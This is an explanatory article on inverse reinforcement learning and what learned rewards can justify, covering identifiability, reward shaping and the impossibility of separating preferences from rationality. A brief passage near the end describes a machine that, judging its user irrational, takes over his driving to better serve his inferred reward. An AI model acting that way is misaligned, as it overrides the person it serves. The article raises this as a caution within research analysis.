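# Inverse reinforcement learning in driving, sports analytics and recommendation: what learned rewards can and cannot justify

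## How a reward is learned from behaviour and what it is used for

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a numerical rule that would explain what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rule, which awards points for some outcomes and deducts them for others, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most points. Chess suits this approach, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. There is no agreed table of points for driving a car, playing in midfield or choosing a film, so researchers try to estimate one from records of what drivers, players and viewers do.

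Once researchers have estimated a reward from behaviour, they can use it to score a planned manoeuvre, a player or a list of recommended videos. Whether a high score means that the thing scored is good depends on what goes into the estimate, though people can easily assume that it always does.

### A driver behind a slow lorry

Suppose a driver on a two-lane road is stuck behind a slow lorry. The *state* is whatever about the current situation affects what happens next, such as the driver's speed, the gap to the lorry and whether anything is coming the other way. The *actions* are what the driver can do in that state, such as hold back, pull out or brake. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, this driver might pull out seven times in ten when nothing is coming the other way. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. They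 include what the driver does not control, such as the chance that the lorry speeds up halfway through the overtaking.

The *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, with higher numbers for those the driver wants more. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted total reward. Mathematicians call this setup a Markov decision process.

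IRL starts from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and estimates the reward function under which they would be optimal or nearly optimal. In the simplest versions, the researcher chooses *features*, which are measured properties such as seconds saved or hard brakes. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the algorithm estimates only the weights.

### Why estimate a reward instead of copying the driver

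A programmer could skip learning a reward and fit the policy directly, by training a model to map each recorded state to the action that followed it. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, and it has the advantage of not requiring the assumption that the driver was trying to achieve anything. IRL requires that assumption, but it produces a description of the driver's aims, which a planner can use to work out what to do in places where nobody recorded any driving.

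In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) wanted to learn rewards from behaviour for two purposes. The first was scientific, to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Lecture notes from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. The second was to give an artificial agent skilled behaviour. Ng and Russell already recognised the main difficulty, that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

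The best-known argument for the engineering use comes from driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. Both could drive, but neither believed he could write down the exact weights for "driving well". Engineers in that position adjust the weights by hand until the machine drives as they want. Demonstrating good driving is easier, and it is how people teach a young adult to drive. But replaying the teacher's exact path would fail because the traffic is different each time. Abbeel and Ng therefore proposed learning the reward, on the ground that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the most "succinct, robust,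 and transferable definition of the task". They acknowledge that this is a presupposition, and their results do not depend on its being true of any particular driver.

They proved something narrower. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, so two policies with nearly equal feature expectations earn nearly equal reward whatever the weights are, given a cap on their size. The algorithm therefore looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set, and repeats until no weights give the demonstrator more than a negligible lead. A suitable mixture of the policies in the set then performs about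 as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own unknown reward. The algorithm may never recover the true weights, and if the demonstrator cared about something outside the list of features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much that mattered.

Papers on inverse reinforcement learning call the demonstrator an "expert", but the method does not check how good the demonstrator is. Abbeel and Ng's system drives well if the person it learned from drove well, so its quality depends on the choice of demonstrator. A log of ordinary traffic includes whoever was on the road, whether or not they drove well.

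### The maximum-entropy method, step by step

Real drivers do not always take the best route by anyone's weights, including their own. A method that insists on one reward under which the demonstrations beat all alternatives will struggle with such data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who were working with taxi drivers' routes, replaced the best plan with a probability for every plan. Many ways of spreading probability over plans reproduce the average features in the record. They chose the most even one, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. (Entropy is the measure of evenness, hence the name.) The result is a simple formula:

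$$P(\text{plan}) = \frac{e^{\text{reward of the plan}}}{\text{sum of } e^{\text{reward}} \text{ over all plans}}$$

Plans with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and each extra point of reward multiplies a plan's probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7. People choose better-rewarded options exponentially more often, but not always. Fitting the weights is a loop:

1. Guess a weight for each feature.
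2. Compute the probability of each plan under those weights, and from these the average features that the model would produce.
3. Subtract these expected features from the observed ones.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction of the difference, and go back to step 2 until the difference vanishes.

Suppose the driver behind the lorry has three plans, and the starting guess is +0.5 for every second saved and −1 for every hard brake. (The numbers are invented.)

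| Plan | Seconds saved | Hard brakes | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake at once | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 51% |
| Wait for a gap | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 31% |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 19% |

Weighting each plan's features by its probability gives an expected 2.33 seconds saved and 0.51 hard brakes. The driver then waits for a gap, which saves one second with no hard brake. The difference is (1, 0) − (2.33, 0.51) = (−1.33, −0.51), so both weights fall. With a step of one tenth, the weight on a second saved drops from 0.5 to 0.37 and the weight on a hard brake from −1 to −1.05. Each second saved now adds less to the reward, and each hard brake subtracts more. Under the new weights the three probabilities are 38%, 36% and 25%, and the plan the driver took has gained five percentage points.

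On this single trip the loop would never settle, because only a 100% probability of waiting reproduces the observation exactly, and no finite weights give 100%. More trips solve this. If the driver overtakes at once on 30% of trips, waits on 50% and stays behind on 20%, the weights settle at about +0.92 per second and −3.26 per hard brake. One hard brake then cancels out the benefit of 3.6 saved seconds. That exchange rate is a *recovered preference*, meaning what a person wants, as inferred from a fitted reward. Even here, the −3.26 may well partly reflect fear of oncoming traffic, because the overtaking plan is the only one that involves a hard brake and also the only one that puts the car in the oncoming lane.

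Doubling both starting weights keeps their ratio the same, so a hard brake is still worth two seconds, but it raises the probability of overtaking at once from 51% to 67%. Larger weights therefore describe someone who chooses more consistently, though not necessarily someone who wants anything more strongly.

On a road network, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so no computer can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using two sweeps. A backward sweep starts from the possible endpoints and adds up, for every state, the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from there. Each action's share of that sum is its probability. A forward sweep starts from the driver's initial position and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, which is enough to compute the expected features. When each action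 has only one possible outcome, the fitting problem is convex, so the loop cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally optimal.

When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 version favours risky actions merely because they lead to many different places. This happens because it measures evenness over whole paths, which depend partly on luck. A 2010 revision by Ziebart and others counts only the randomness in the person's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the revised version the most popular formulation of IRL at that time.

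### Letting a classifier supply the reward

Each pass through the loop solves the whole decision problem again under new weights, which *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes as extremely computationally intensive in large domains. The loop also requires the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the situation, and nobody has a complete model of how traffic reacts to a lane change. Adversarial methods avoid both problems by training two models against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier learns to tell human behaviour from imitated behaviour, and the imitator receives more reward when the classifier rates its actions as more human. The imitator improves and the classifier retrains on the new imitations, until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

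When the classifier's output is used as a reward, its ideal value for an action in a given state is the human frequency divided by the sum of the human and imitator frequencies, as Rawat and Rust set out. It therefore measures how much more often people take an action than the current imitator does. If the imitator were perfect, the output would be one half everywhere and could not rank actions. It also depends on the dynamics of the training environment. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, splits the classifier's internal score into a reward and a term for the value of the state an action leads to, then keeps only the reward. In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged ant trained with GAIL failed completely after two of its legs were disabled, while the AIRL reward allowed it to learn a new crawling gait. Their proof that the split recovers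 the true reward, up to a constant, assumes that each action has a deterministic outcome and that the reward depends only on the state. A penalty for hard braking in traffic meets neither condition, so the split is approximate there.

### The same model in economics

Economists had reached the exponential formula, which computer scientists call softmax, well before IRL existed. They used it in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who pick one option at a time while looking ahead. In 1987 Rust extended McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. In Rust's model the driver always picks the best plan, but the analyst cannot see everything that makes a plan best on a given trip, such as the driver being late or the sun being low. If these hidden factors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, the choices the analyst sees have exactly the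 softmax probabilities. Rawat and Rust work through the equivalence and find that the later, choice-only version of maximum-entropy IRL is nearly identical to the economists' model.

The two approaches share the same equations but interpret them differently. An economist of this school would assume that the driver who stayed behind the lorry had a reason that is missing from the data, whereas Ziebart and colleagues wrote of noise and imperfect behaviour. Fitting the equations to the same choices cannot show which interpretation is right, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to treat the driver's choices as evidence of what is good for the driver.

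Economists openly use recovered preferences to judge whether a policy would leave people better off. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that Gillingham and colleagues published in 2022. Denmark had long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate had varied little, so there was little evidence of what a lower one would do. The researchers estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, as measured by the recovered preferences, while raising more revenue and cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

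### Five claims a learned reward may have to support

A forecast of one driver's next move and a judgement on a national tax are far apart, and the same kind of fitted reward can stand behind either. The claims that people rest on such rewards can be put in order of strength:

1. **It predicts behaviour.** The weights forecast what the driver will do on trips that nobody used to fit them. Researchers call this held-out prediction.
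2. **It yields an agent that behaves alike.** A car that plans with the weights overtakes about as often as the driver did, and brakes about as hard. This has to hold over a whole journey, in which every small error changes the situation that comes next.
3. **It measures resemblance.** Give the reward a manoeuvre that appears in no record, and the score tells how closely it resembles human driving. The scores must put unfamiliar manoeuvres in the right order, including ones that no sensible driver would try.
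4. **It measures quality.** A manoeuvre with a higher score is safer, or in some other stated sense better driving. Support for this has to come from outside the demonstrations: from crash records, say, or in sport from results, or from judges who have not seen the scores.
5. **It says what ought to be done.** This is a normative claim, a claim about what is good or right as opposed to what people do. The car *should* overtake when the weights favour it. However exactly those weights capture what the driver wants, they give no say to the person in the oncoming car.

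## Which rewards fit the same behaviour: results from theory

Suppose researchers have recorded the driver behind the lorry on an unlimited number of trips. The driver follows the maximum-entropy formula exactly and has correct beliefs about the road, and the researchers know both the dynamics and the driver's discount factor. They know the driver's policy perfectly, because the share of trips on which the driver overtakes in a given state converges to the probability of overtaking there. They still cannot work out the reward, because many different rewards imply exactly that policy. Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*, meaning that the data and assumptions together allow more than one answer.

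The choice among rewards that fit the same behaviour matters when someone uses the reward to score single actions, or to plan on a road where nobody recorded the driver. It makes no difference when predicting the same driver on the same road.

### Choices reveal only differences in long-run value

Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ for the discount factor. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

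$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,E[V(s')]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $E$ averages over the states that might come next, and $V(s')$ is the value of being in $s'$ and choosing from there on. In the maximum-entropy model the driver takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

and $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum on the bottom. Now take two actions, $a$ and $b$, in the same state and divide one probability by the other. The sum cancels, and taking logarithms gives

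$$\log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi(b|s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

The left-hand side is everything we can learn about the two actions from behaviour. The right-hand side is a difference, so adding 10 to the value of every action in some state would not change the observed behaviour. Each value also combines the immediate reward with later rewards, so a driver who often overtakes may like either overtaking itself or the empty road beyond the lorry.

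Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that behaviour leaves one unknown per state in the reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $n \times k$ rewards to find, but behaviour provides only $n \times (k-1)$ independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. In a problem with 1,000 states and five actions, the data can determine 4,000 independent combinations of the 5,000 rewards.

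The maximum-entropy assumption already rules out many rewards. If the driver always took a best action, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any record, because it makes every action optimal. A driver who chooses with some randomness also reveals *how much* better one action is than another, though only relative to the amount of randomness. Researchers set that amount to 1 by convention, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) do in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

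### A reward that fits any behaviour

One reward that fits perfectly takes no inference to find. Set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$$

To check that it works, suppose that $V(s) = 0$ in every state, so future value adds nothing to $Q$. Then $Q = \log \pi$, and putting this into the formula gives back the observed policy $\pi$. The assumption holds because $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities in $s$, and $\log 1 = 0$.

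A log-probability reward can fit the behaviour of a careful driver, a drunk one, or one who tosses a coin at every junction, provided that every action has some chance of happening. This reward only restates how likely the driver is to take each action. A perfect fit to behaviour is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a researcher has identified what someone wants.

### The family of rewards with the same policy

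Starting from any reward that fits, one can generate others:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,E[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where $h$ gives each state any number one likes. It works like a deposit. The driver receives $h$ on the way into a state and pays the same amount back on the way out, so over a whole trip the receipts and repayments cancel. The only amount left over is $-h$ for the starting state, which no choice of the driver's can affect. Ng, Harada and Russell described this construction in 1999 under the name *potential-based reward shaping*.

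Cao and colleagues prove that, for maximum-entropy choosers, the family contains every reward that fits the observed policy. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both those values and that policy. The log-probability reward is the member with $h = V$.

In a small version of the lorry example, the discount factor is 0.9 and staying behind the lorry has a value of 0. Overtaking has an immediate reward of $-1$, for the effort and stress, and leads one step later to a clear road with a reward of 2, after which the trip ends. The long-run value of overtaking is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$, so the driver overtakes with probability $e^{0.8}/(1+e^{0.8})$, or 69%. We call this reward function the clear-road reward.

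If $h$ is now 2 on the clear road and 0 everywhere else, the reward for overtaking itself is 0.8 and the reward for being on the clear road is 0. We can call this the thrill reward, because it describes a driver who enjoys overtaking and does not care what lies beyond the lorry. It also gives a 69% probability of overtaking.

| | Staying behind | Overtaking | Clear road | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
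| Clear-road reward | 0 | −1 | 2 | 69% |
| Thrill reward | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
| Log-probability reward | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 | 69% |

This table should worry anyone who uses a learned reward to score single moments of driving or of a football match. Under the clear-road reward, overtaking is the worst moment of the trip and the clear road is the best, but under the thrill reward, overtaking is the best. The only result common to all three rows is that overtaking beats staying behind by 0.8 in long-run value. The data therefore support comparing the long-run values of two actions available in the same state, but comparisons of immediate rewards, or of actions taken in different states, depend partly on which $h$ the method happened to produce.

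### The same two rewards on a new road

On a second road, the oncoming traffic is heavier and only half the attempts to overtake succeed. A failed attempt leaves the car behind the lorry, which is worth 0. Under the clear-road reward, overtaking is now worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 2 = -0.1$, and the predicted probability that the driver tries it is 47.5%. The thrill reward is the same whether or not the attempt succeeds, so the value is still 0.8 and the predicted probability is still 69%.

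If the clear-road reward is the driver's real one, a car that plans with the thrill reward picks the wrong act, because it overtakes where staying behind is better. On this road the mistake costs only 0.1 per attempt. On a road where one attempt in ten succeeds it costs 0.82, and the thrill reward still rates the attempt at 0.8. (If the driver really does overtake for the thrill, the clear-road reward is the one that misleads.)

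The old record does not even limit the long-run value of overtaking on the new road. If the clear road has value $w$, the reward for overtaking itself must be $0.8 - 0.9w$ to fit the old record. The long-run value of overtaking on the new road is then $0.8 - 0.45w$, which can be any number because $w$ can be any number.

The problem arises because the shaping term averages over outcomes using the old road's success rate. If the thrill reward instead depended on the outcome, giving 0.8 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, overtaking on the new road would be worth −0.1, exactly as it is under the clear-road reward. The shaping of 1999 depends on individual outcomes in this way, and Cao and colleagues note that it leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. But no attempt failed on the old road, so a record from that road cannot show what the reward for failure should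 be.

Economists care about this ambiguity because of an argument Robert Lucas made in 1976. When a government changes its rules, people change how they behave, so patterns fitted under the old rules mislead. Economists estimate preferences because these are supposed to stay the same when the rules change. But as Rawat and Rust point out, rewards that fit old behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour once the dynamics change. To predict behaviour under new rules, a researcher has to pick the right reward from those that fit, and this takes an assumption or a different kind of data.

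### Anchor actions

Economists usually assume that they already know the reward of one *anchor action* in every state. This supplies the missing number for each state. The known rewards and the observed probabilities give the anchor's long-run value in each state. The log ratios then give the values of all the other actions, and subtracting the discounted future value from each leaves its immediate reward.

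In the example, the researcher needs one anchor behind the lorry and another on the clear road. Zero seems a fair reward for staying behind the lorry. On the clear road the only action is to drive on. If the researcher sets the reward for this to zero as well, the result is the thrill reward, which fits the behaviour perfectly but leads to the wrong advice on the new road. Setting it to 2 gives the clear-road reward. The behavioural data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the anchor. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". It is easier to believe where an action does yield nothing, such as a reader's decision to stop reading a serial.

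Van der Laan and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the researcher fixes the *average* reward in each state under some reference policy. An anchor action is the special case where the reference policy always takes that action. The general version is useful because the researcher could get the average from separate data with directly observed rewards, rather than assume it is zero.

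Other models assume that the reward depends only on a short list of weighted features. When there are fewer weights than free probabilities, often only one set of weights fits the behaviour, but this depends on the list being right.

### Watching the same driver on two roads

A researcher who can record the driver on both roads needs to assume less. Let $c$ be the reward for overtaking and $w$ the reward for the clear road, with staying behind at 0. The observed frequencies of 69% and 47.5% give two equations:

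$$c + 0.9w = 0.8 \qquad\qquad c + 0.45w = -0.1$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $w = 2$ and $c = -1$, which is the clear-road reward. A thrill-seeker would have overtaken 69% of the time on both roads.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two choosers who are assumed to share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. If the two situations differ enough, at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant. They differ enough when no shaping term built from a non-constant $h$ in one situation equals, for every state and action, a shaping term built from a non-constant $h$ in the other. Finding that no reward fits is also useful, because it shows that an assumption is false. Perhaps the driver wanted different things on the two roads, or misjudged one of them.

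Varying the discount factor works the same way. A driver with the clear-road reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would overtake half the time on the old road, while changing a thrill-seeker's discount factor would not change how often they overtake. But it is hard to see how anyone would learn that two drivers have the same reward and differ only in their discount factors, so using two roads is more practical.

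The roads also have to differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be nearly redundant, so small errors in the measured frequencies become large errors in the reward. Suppose 95% of attempts succeed on the second road, so the driver overtakes 67% of the time there, but the researcher measures 68%. The estimated worth of the clear road then drops from 2 to 0.99, and the estimated cost of overtaking from 1 to 0.09. The same one-point error on the road with 50% success gives estimates of 1.91 and 0.92. A researcher would therefore learn very little from two similar stretches of motorway, however many cars used them.

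It may be possible to predict behaviour well without knowing the full reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who optimise the same reward under different dynamics. As Rawat and Rust summarise it, the paper shows that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, what is learned from the experts carries over to new dynamics even where the reward remains ambiguous.

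Observing choices up to a known deadline can replace observing them in a second environment. At the last step, the only future reward is the final payoff, so a researcher who knows that payoff can infer differences in immediate reward from the choices made there. Earlier choices then show how the chooser values later states. Cao and colleagues work out when this determines the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change as the deadline approaches, every state must be reachable by the same time, and the actions must be varied enough.

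### Rewards that depend only on the state

Rawat and Rust explain that when rewards may depend on actions, AIRL's split of the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term is arbitrary, because a change in one can offset any change in the other. This is why AIRL's proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state.

In the lorry example, the assumption sets the reward for overtaking to zero, so the clear road must be worth $0.8/0.9$, or about 0.89. Overtaking on the new road is then worth 0.4, which predicts that the driver overtakes 60% of the time. This is closer to the true 47.5% than the thrill reward's prediction. But a car using this reward would still overtake when staying behind is better, because the driver dislikes overtaking and the reward leaves that out.

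In larger problems, the data can sometimes refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if the observed policy satisfies a system of equations with one unknown per state and many more equations than unknowns. Most policies will not satisfy it, although some solution always exists when there is only a single decision to explain, as here. Even when a state-only reward exists, there may be many. For environments with deterministic outcomes, they prove that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. They add that the paper introducing AIRL was imprecise about the role of actions in its own condition, and that the condition is too weak on some readings.

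A viewer who strictly alternates between choosing a film and watching one does not meet the requirement. The viewer would behave the same if the reward of every choosing screen rose by any fixed amount and the reward of every film fell by that amount divided by $\beta$. The viewer's choices can therefore show which films are better than others, but not whether watching is better than browsing.

### Planning with the middle of the set

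Sometimes a planner must act in a new environment when there is no second road, no believable anchor and no reason to rule out rewards for actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what the planner should do then. They use the term *feasible set* for all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Many existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set. Another approach guards against the worst reward in the set, which can make the planner too cautious. It also requires someone to choose limits on the rewards, because the set is unbounded and without limits every policy could be infinitely bad.

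When many reward functions fit the same behaviour, one option is to average over them. A fixed policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so averaging that total over the set gives the same result as computing it once under the average reward function. A planner that maximises the average therefore needs only that one reward function (the centroid of the set).

The centroid depends on where one draws the boundary. A common choice is a box in which every reward lies between −1 and 1, with equal weight everywhere. Lazzati and Metelli show that, despite the equal weighting, this choice favours certain behaviour before anyone has observed anything, because some policies take up more of the box than others. They reshape the region so that every policy the demonstrator might have followed gets an equal volume, and derive a formula for the new region's centroid.

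In the lorry example, with staying behind held at 0, the ordinary box gives a centroid of 0.45 for overtaking and 0.39 for the clear road. On the new road, this centroid predicts a 65% chance of overtaking, and a car that plans with it overtakes. A fairer boundary would change these numbers, but it would still only express the researcher's ignorance even-handedly and would add no evidence about the driver. A centroid may be sensible to plan with, but there is no reason to think it more likely than nearby rewards to be what the driver wants.

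### Predictions that survive

Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the family. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show that a model can determine a *counterfactual*, a prediction about conditions that nobody has observed, without determining the reward. They give results for changes to payoffs and to the available options. In their examples of firms entering and leaving a market and farmers deciding how to use land, the data are enough to answer some of the interesting questions but not others.

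Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, for maximum-entropy agents, all rewards that fit the same behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor do not change. Shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, which cancels in the difference. A researcher can therefore compare policies using the log-probability reward, even though it is trivial.

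The result also covers taking options away, such as removing a feature from a platform. Suppose the authorities put up a no-overtaking sign on the old road. The driver's average reward falls from 0.55 ($0.69 \times 0.8$) to 0, and the loss is 0.55 under all three rewards in the table. This calculation treats the driver's variation between trips as noise. If the driver instead had a good reason for each overtaking that the researcher could not see, as economists who follow Rust assume, the loss is 1.17, again under all three rewards. The size of the loss therefore depends on how the randomness is interpreted, even when it doesn't depend on the choice of reward.

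Rewards that fit the same behaviour generally give different predictions for new dynamics or a different discount factor. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues conclude that the data give a single answer to only a narrow set of counterfactuals in dynamic choice models. For the rest, they propose working out the range of answers that the data and some mild assumptions allow. Suppose a researcher assumes that the reward for overtaking itself is between −2 and 0. On the road where half the attempts succeed, the long-run value of overtaking then lies between −0.6 and 0.4, and the driver overtakes between 35% and 60% of the time. That range includes the true 47.5%, but the researcher still can't tell whether the attempt is worth making.

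## Telling preferences from mistakes: proofs and simulations

So far we have assumed that the driver follows the maximum-entropy formula exactly and knows the odds on every road. Real drivers misjudge risks, look only a few seconds ahead and act out of habit. Once researchers allow for this, they must use one record of a driver's behavior to infer both what he wants and how well he pursues it.

Suppose a man tailgates on his way to work, which saves him one minute a trip but adds 1 in 10,000 to his chance of a crash. If he knows this and weighs it up, his choice implies that he considers a crash less bad than losing 10,000 minutes, or about a week, because one ten-thousandth of that loss must be smaller than the minute he saves. If he believes the added risk is 1 in 100,000, the bound is 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks. If he believes there is no added risk, there is no bound. His driving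 is the same in all three cases, so it limits only the product of the added risk he believes in and how bad he considers a crash, measured in minutes.

Watching the driver on a second road separated the clear-road reward from the thrill reward, but it may not reveal whether he misjudges risk. If the tailgater underestimates every risk tenfold, he behaves on every road exactly like a driver who judges risks correctly and minds crashes a tenth as much.

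### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

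Even a researcher who knows $\pi$ perfectly cannot rule out a single reward. For any reward there is a planner that turns it into $\pi$, such as the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Here are four pairs that all fit the tailgater:

| Planner | Reward | Resulting account of the tailgater |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best-rewarded action | +1 for tailgating | He loves tailgating |
| Takes the worst-rewarded action | −1 for tailgating | He hates it, and always does what he hates |
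| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Weighs time against risk, but puts the risk at a tenth of its true size | +1 per minute saved, −50,000 for a crash | He misjudges the risk |

The anti-rational account fits any policy. Let $-p$ be the planner that, given any reward, returns the policy $p$ would return for the negative of that reward. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ applied to $R$, because the two minus signs cancel.

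The *regret* of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy under the observed person's real reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, whatever policy a machine adopts after watching the person, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. To see why, take the reward for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart. If the machine's policy is in the upper half of that range, flipping the sign of the reward puts it in the lower half. The person's recorded behavior is consistent with both signs, so either could be the real reward.

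Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs of planner and reward that describe a driver who always does what he hates pathological. But the record of his driving does not exclude them, so anyone who does is using knowledge from elsewhere. They give the example of a study by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who inferred the preferences of simulated diners walking past vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. The inference worked fairly well, but it considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even then, some results left open whether the diner chose very noisily or failed to foresee his own temptation.

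### Why choosing the simplest pair does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule would select the wrong pairs. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every compatible pair has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy.

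The absurd pairs are barely longer than this minimum. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, together with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This reward is closely related to the log-probability reward and just as empty. A planner that ignores the reward is about as short, and the anti-rational version adds only a couple of minus signs. A sensible account of the tailgater is longer because it must also describe where and how he goes wrong. Flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner in that account leaves its length about the same, so we cannot use simplicity to determine even whether he likes or dislikes crashes.

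The argument depends on the choice of programming language, as they acknowledge. It also assumes that there is no short way to derive the pattern of mistakes from the policy, which may not be true. If the shortest way to describe a driver's behaviour is to describe his aims and failings, the program for the policy already contains both, though someone would still have to know which parts to read as aims.

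### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for whatever picks out one pair from those that produce the same policy. Observing behaviour cannot supply this assumption, because all those pairs predict the same observations. In their example, a contestant at a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. These reactions are also behaviour, so by the theorem they reveal nothing about what he wants unless someone assumes that shame and regret are signs of having missed a goal. People make this assumption constantly, and they often agree about which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough, but they warn against a machine whose goal is to minimise shame.

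They compare the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what is the case implies what ought to be. The comparison is looser than it looks, because a normative assumption in their sense helps to establish what the tailgater wants, which is still a fact about him. Whether he ought to tailgate also depends on the people in the car ahead.

If a machine aims to satisfy the tailgater's preferences and concludes that he misjudges risk, it can score higher on his own reward function by taking over the driving. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as the darker side of the argument that robots should not blindly obey irrational people.

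### How wrong the assumed planner may be

In practice, researchers assume one planner and fit the reward. Most assume that people always take a best action or follow one of two versions of the exponential formula. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study how far people may depart from such an assumption before the inferred reward is wrong, even with unlimited data.

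Let $f$ be the assumed rule that turns rewards into behaviour, and $g$ the rule that the person really follows. The algorithm sees $g(R)$ and looks for a reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R) = g(R)$. Skalse and Abate accept $\hat R$ if it ranks all policies in the same order as $R$ does, or, by a looser standard, if it makes the same policies optimal. Provided that $f$ would pass this test if it were correct, they prove that it is safe exactly when

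$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some change $t$ that preserves the ranking (or the optimal policies). In other words, the real person must behave as the assumed person would with a different but equivalent reward. They also prove which changes preserve the ranking: multiplying the reward by a positive number, reward shaping, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its average, and combinations of these.

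The condition separates harmless errors from harmful ones. A driver who chooses twice as consistently as the researcher assumed acts as the assumed driver would with every reward doubled. Doubling preserves the ranking, so this error does no harm. The tailgater who underestimates risk tenfold acts as the assumed driver would with the crash penalty divided by ten and the value of a minute unchanged, which is not an equivalent reward. If a crash is as bad for him as losing 50,000 minutes, a researcher who assumes that he knows the odds infers a penalty of only 5,000. A car that plans with this figure and the true odds also tailgates, and on each trip it saves one minute by accepting a risk that is as bad for him as losing five.

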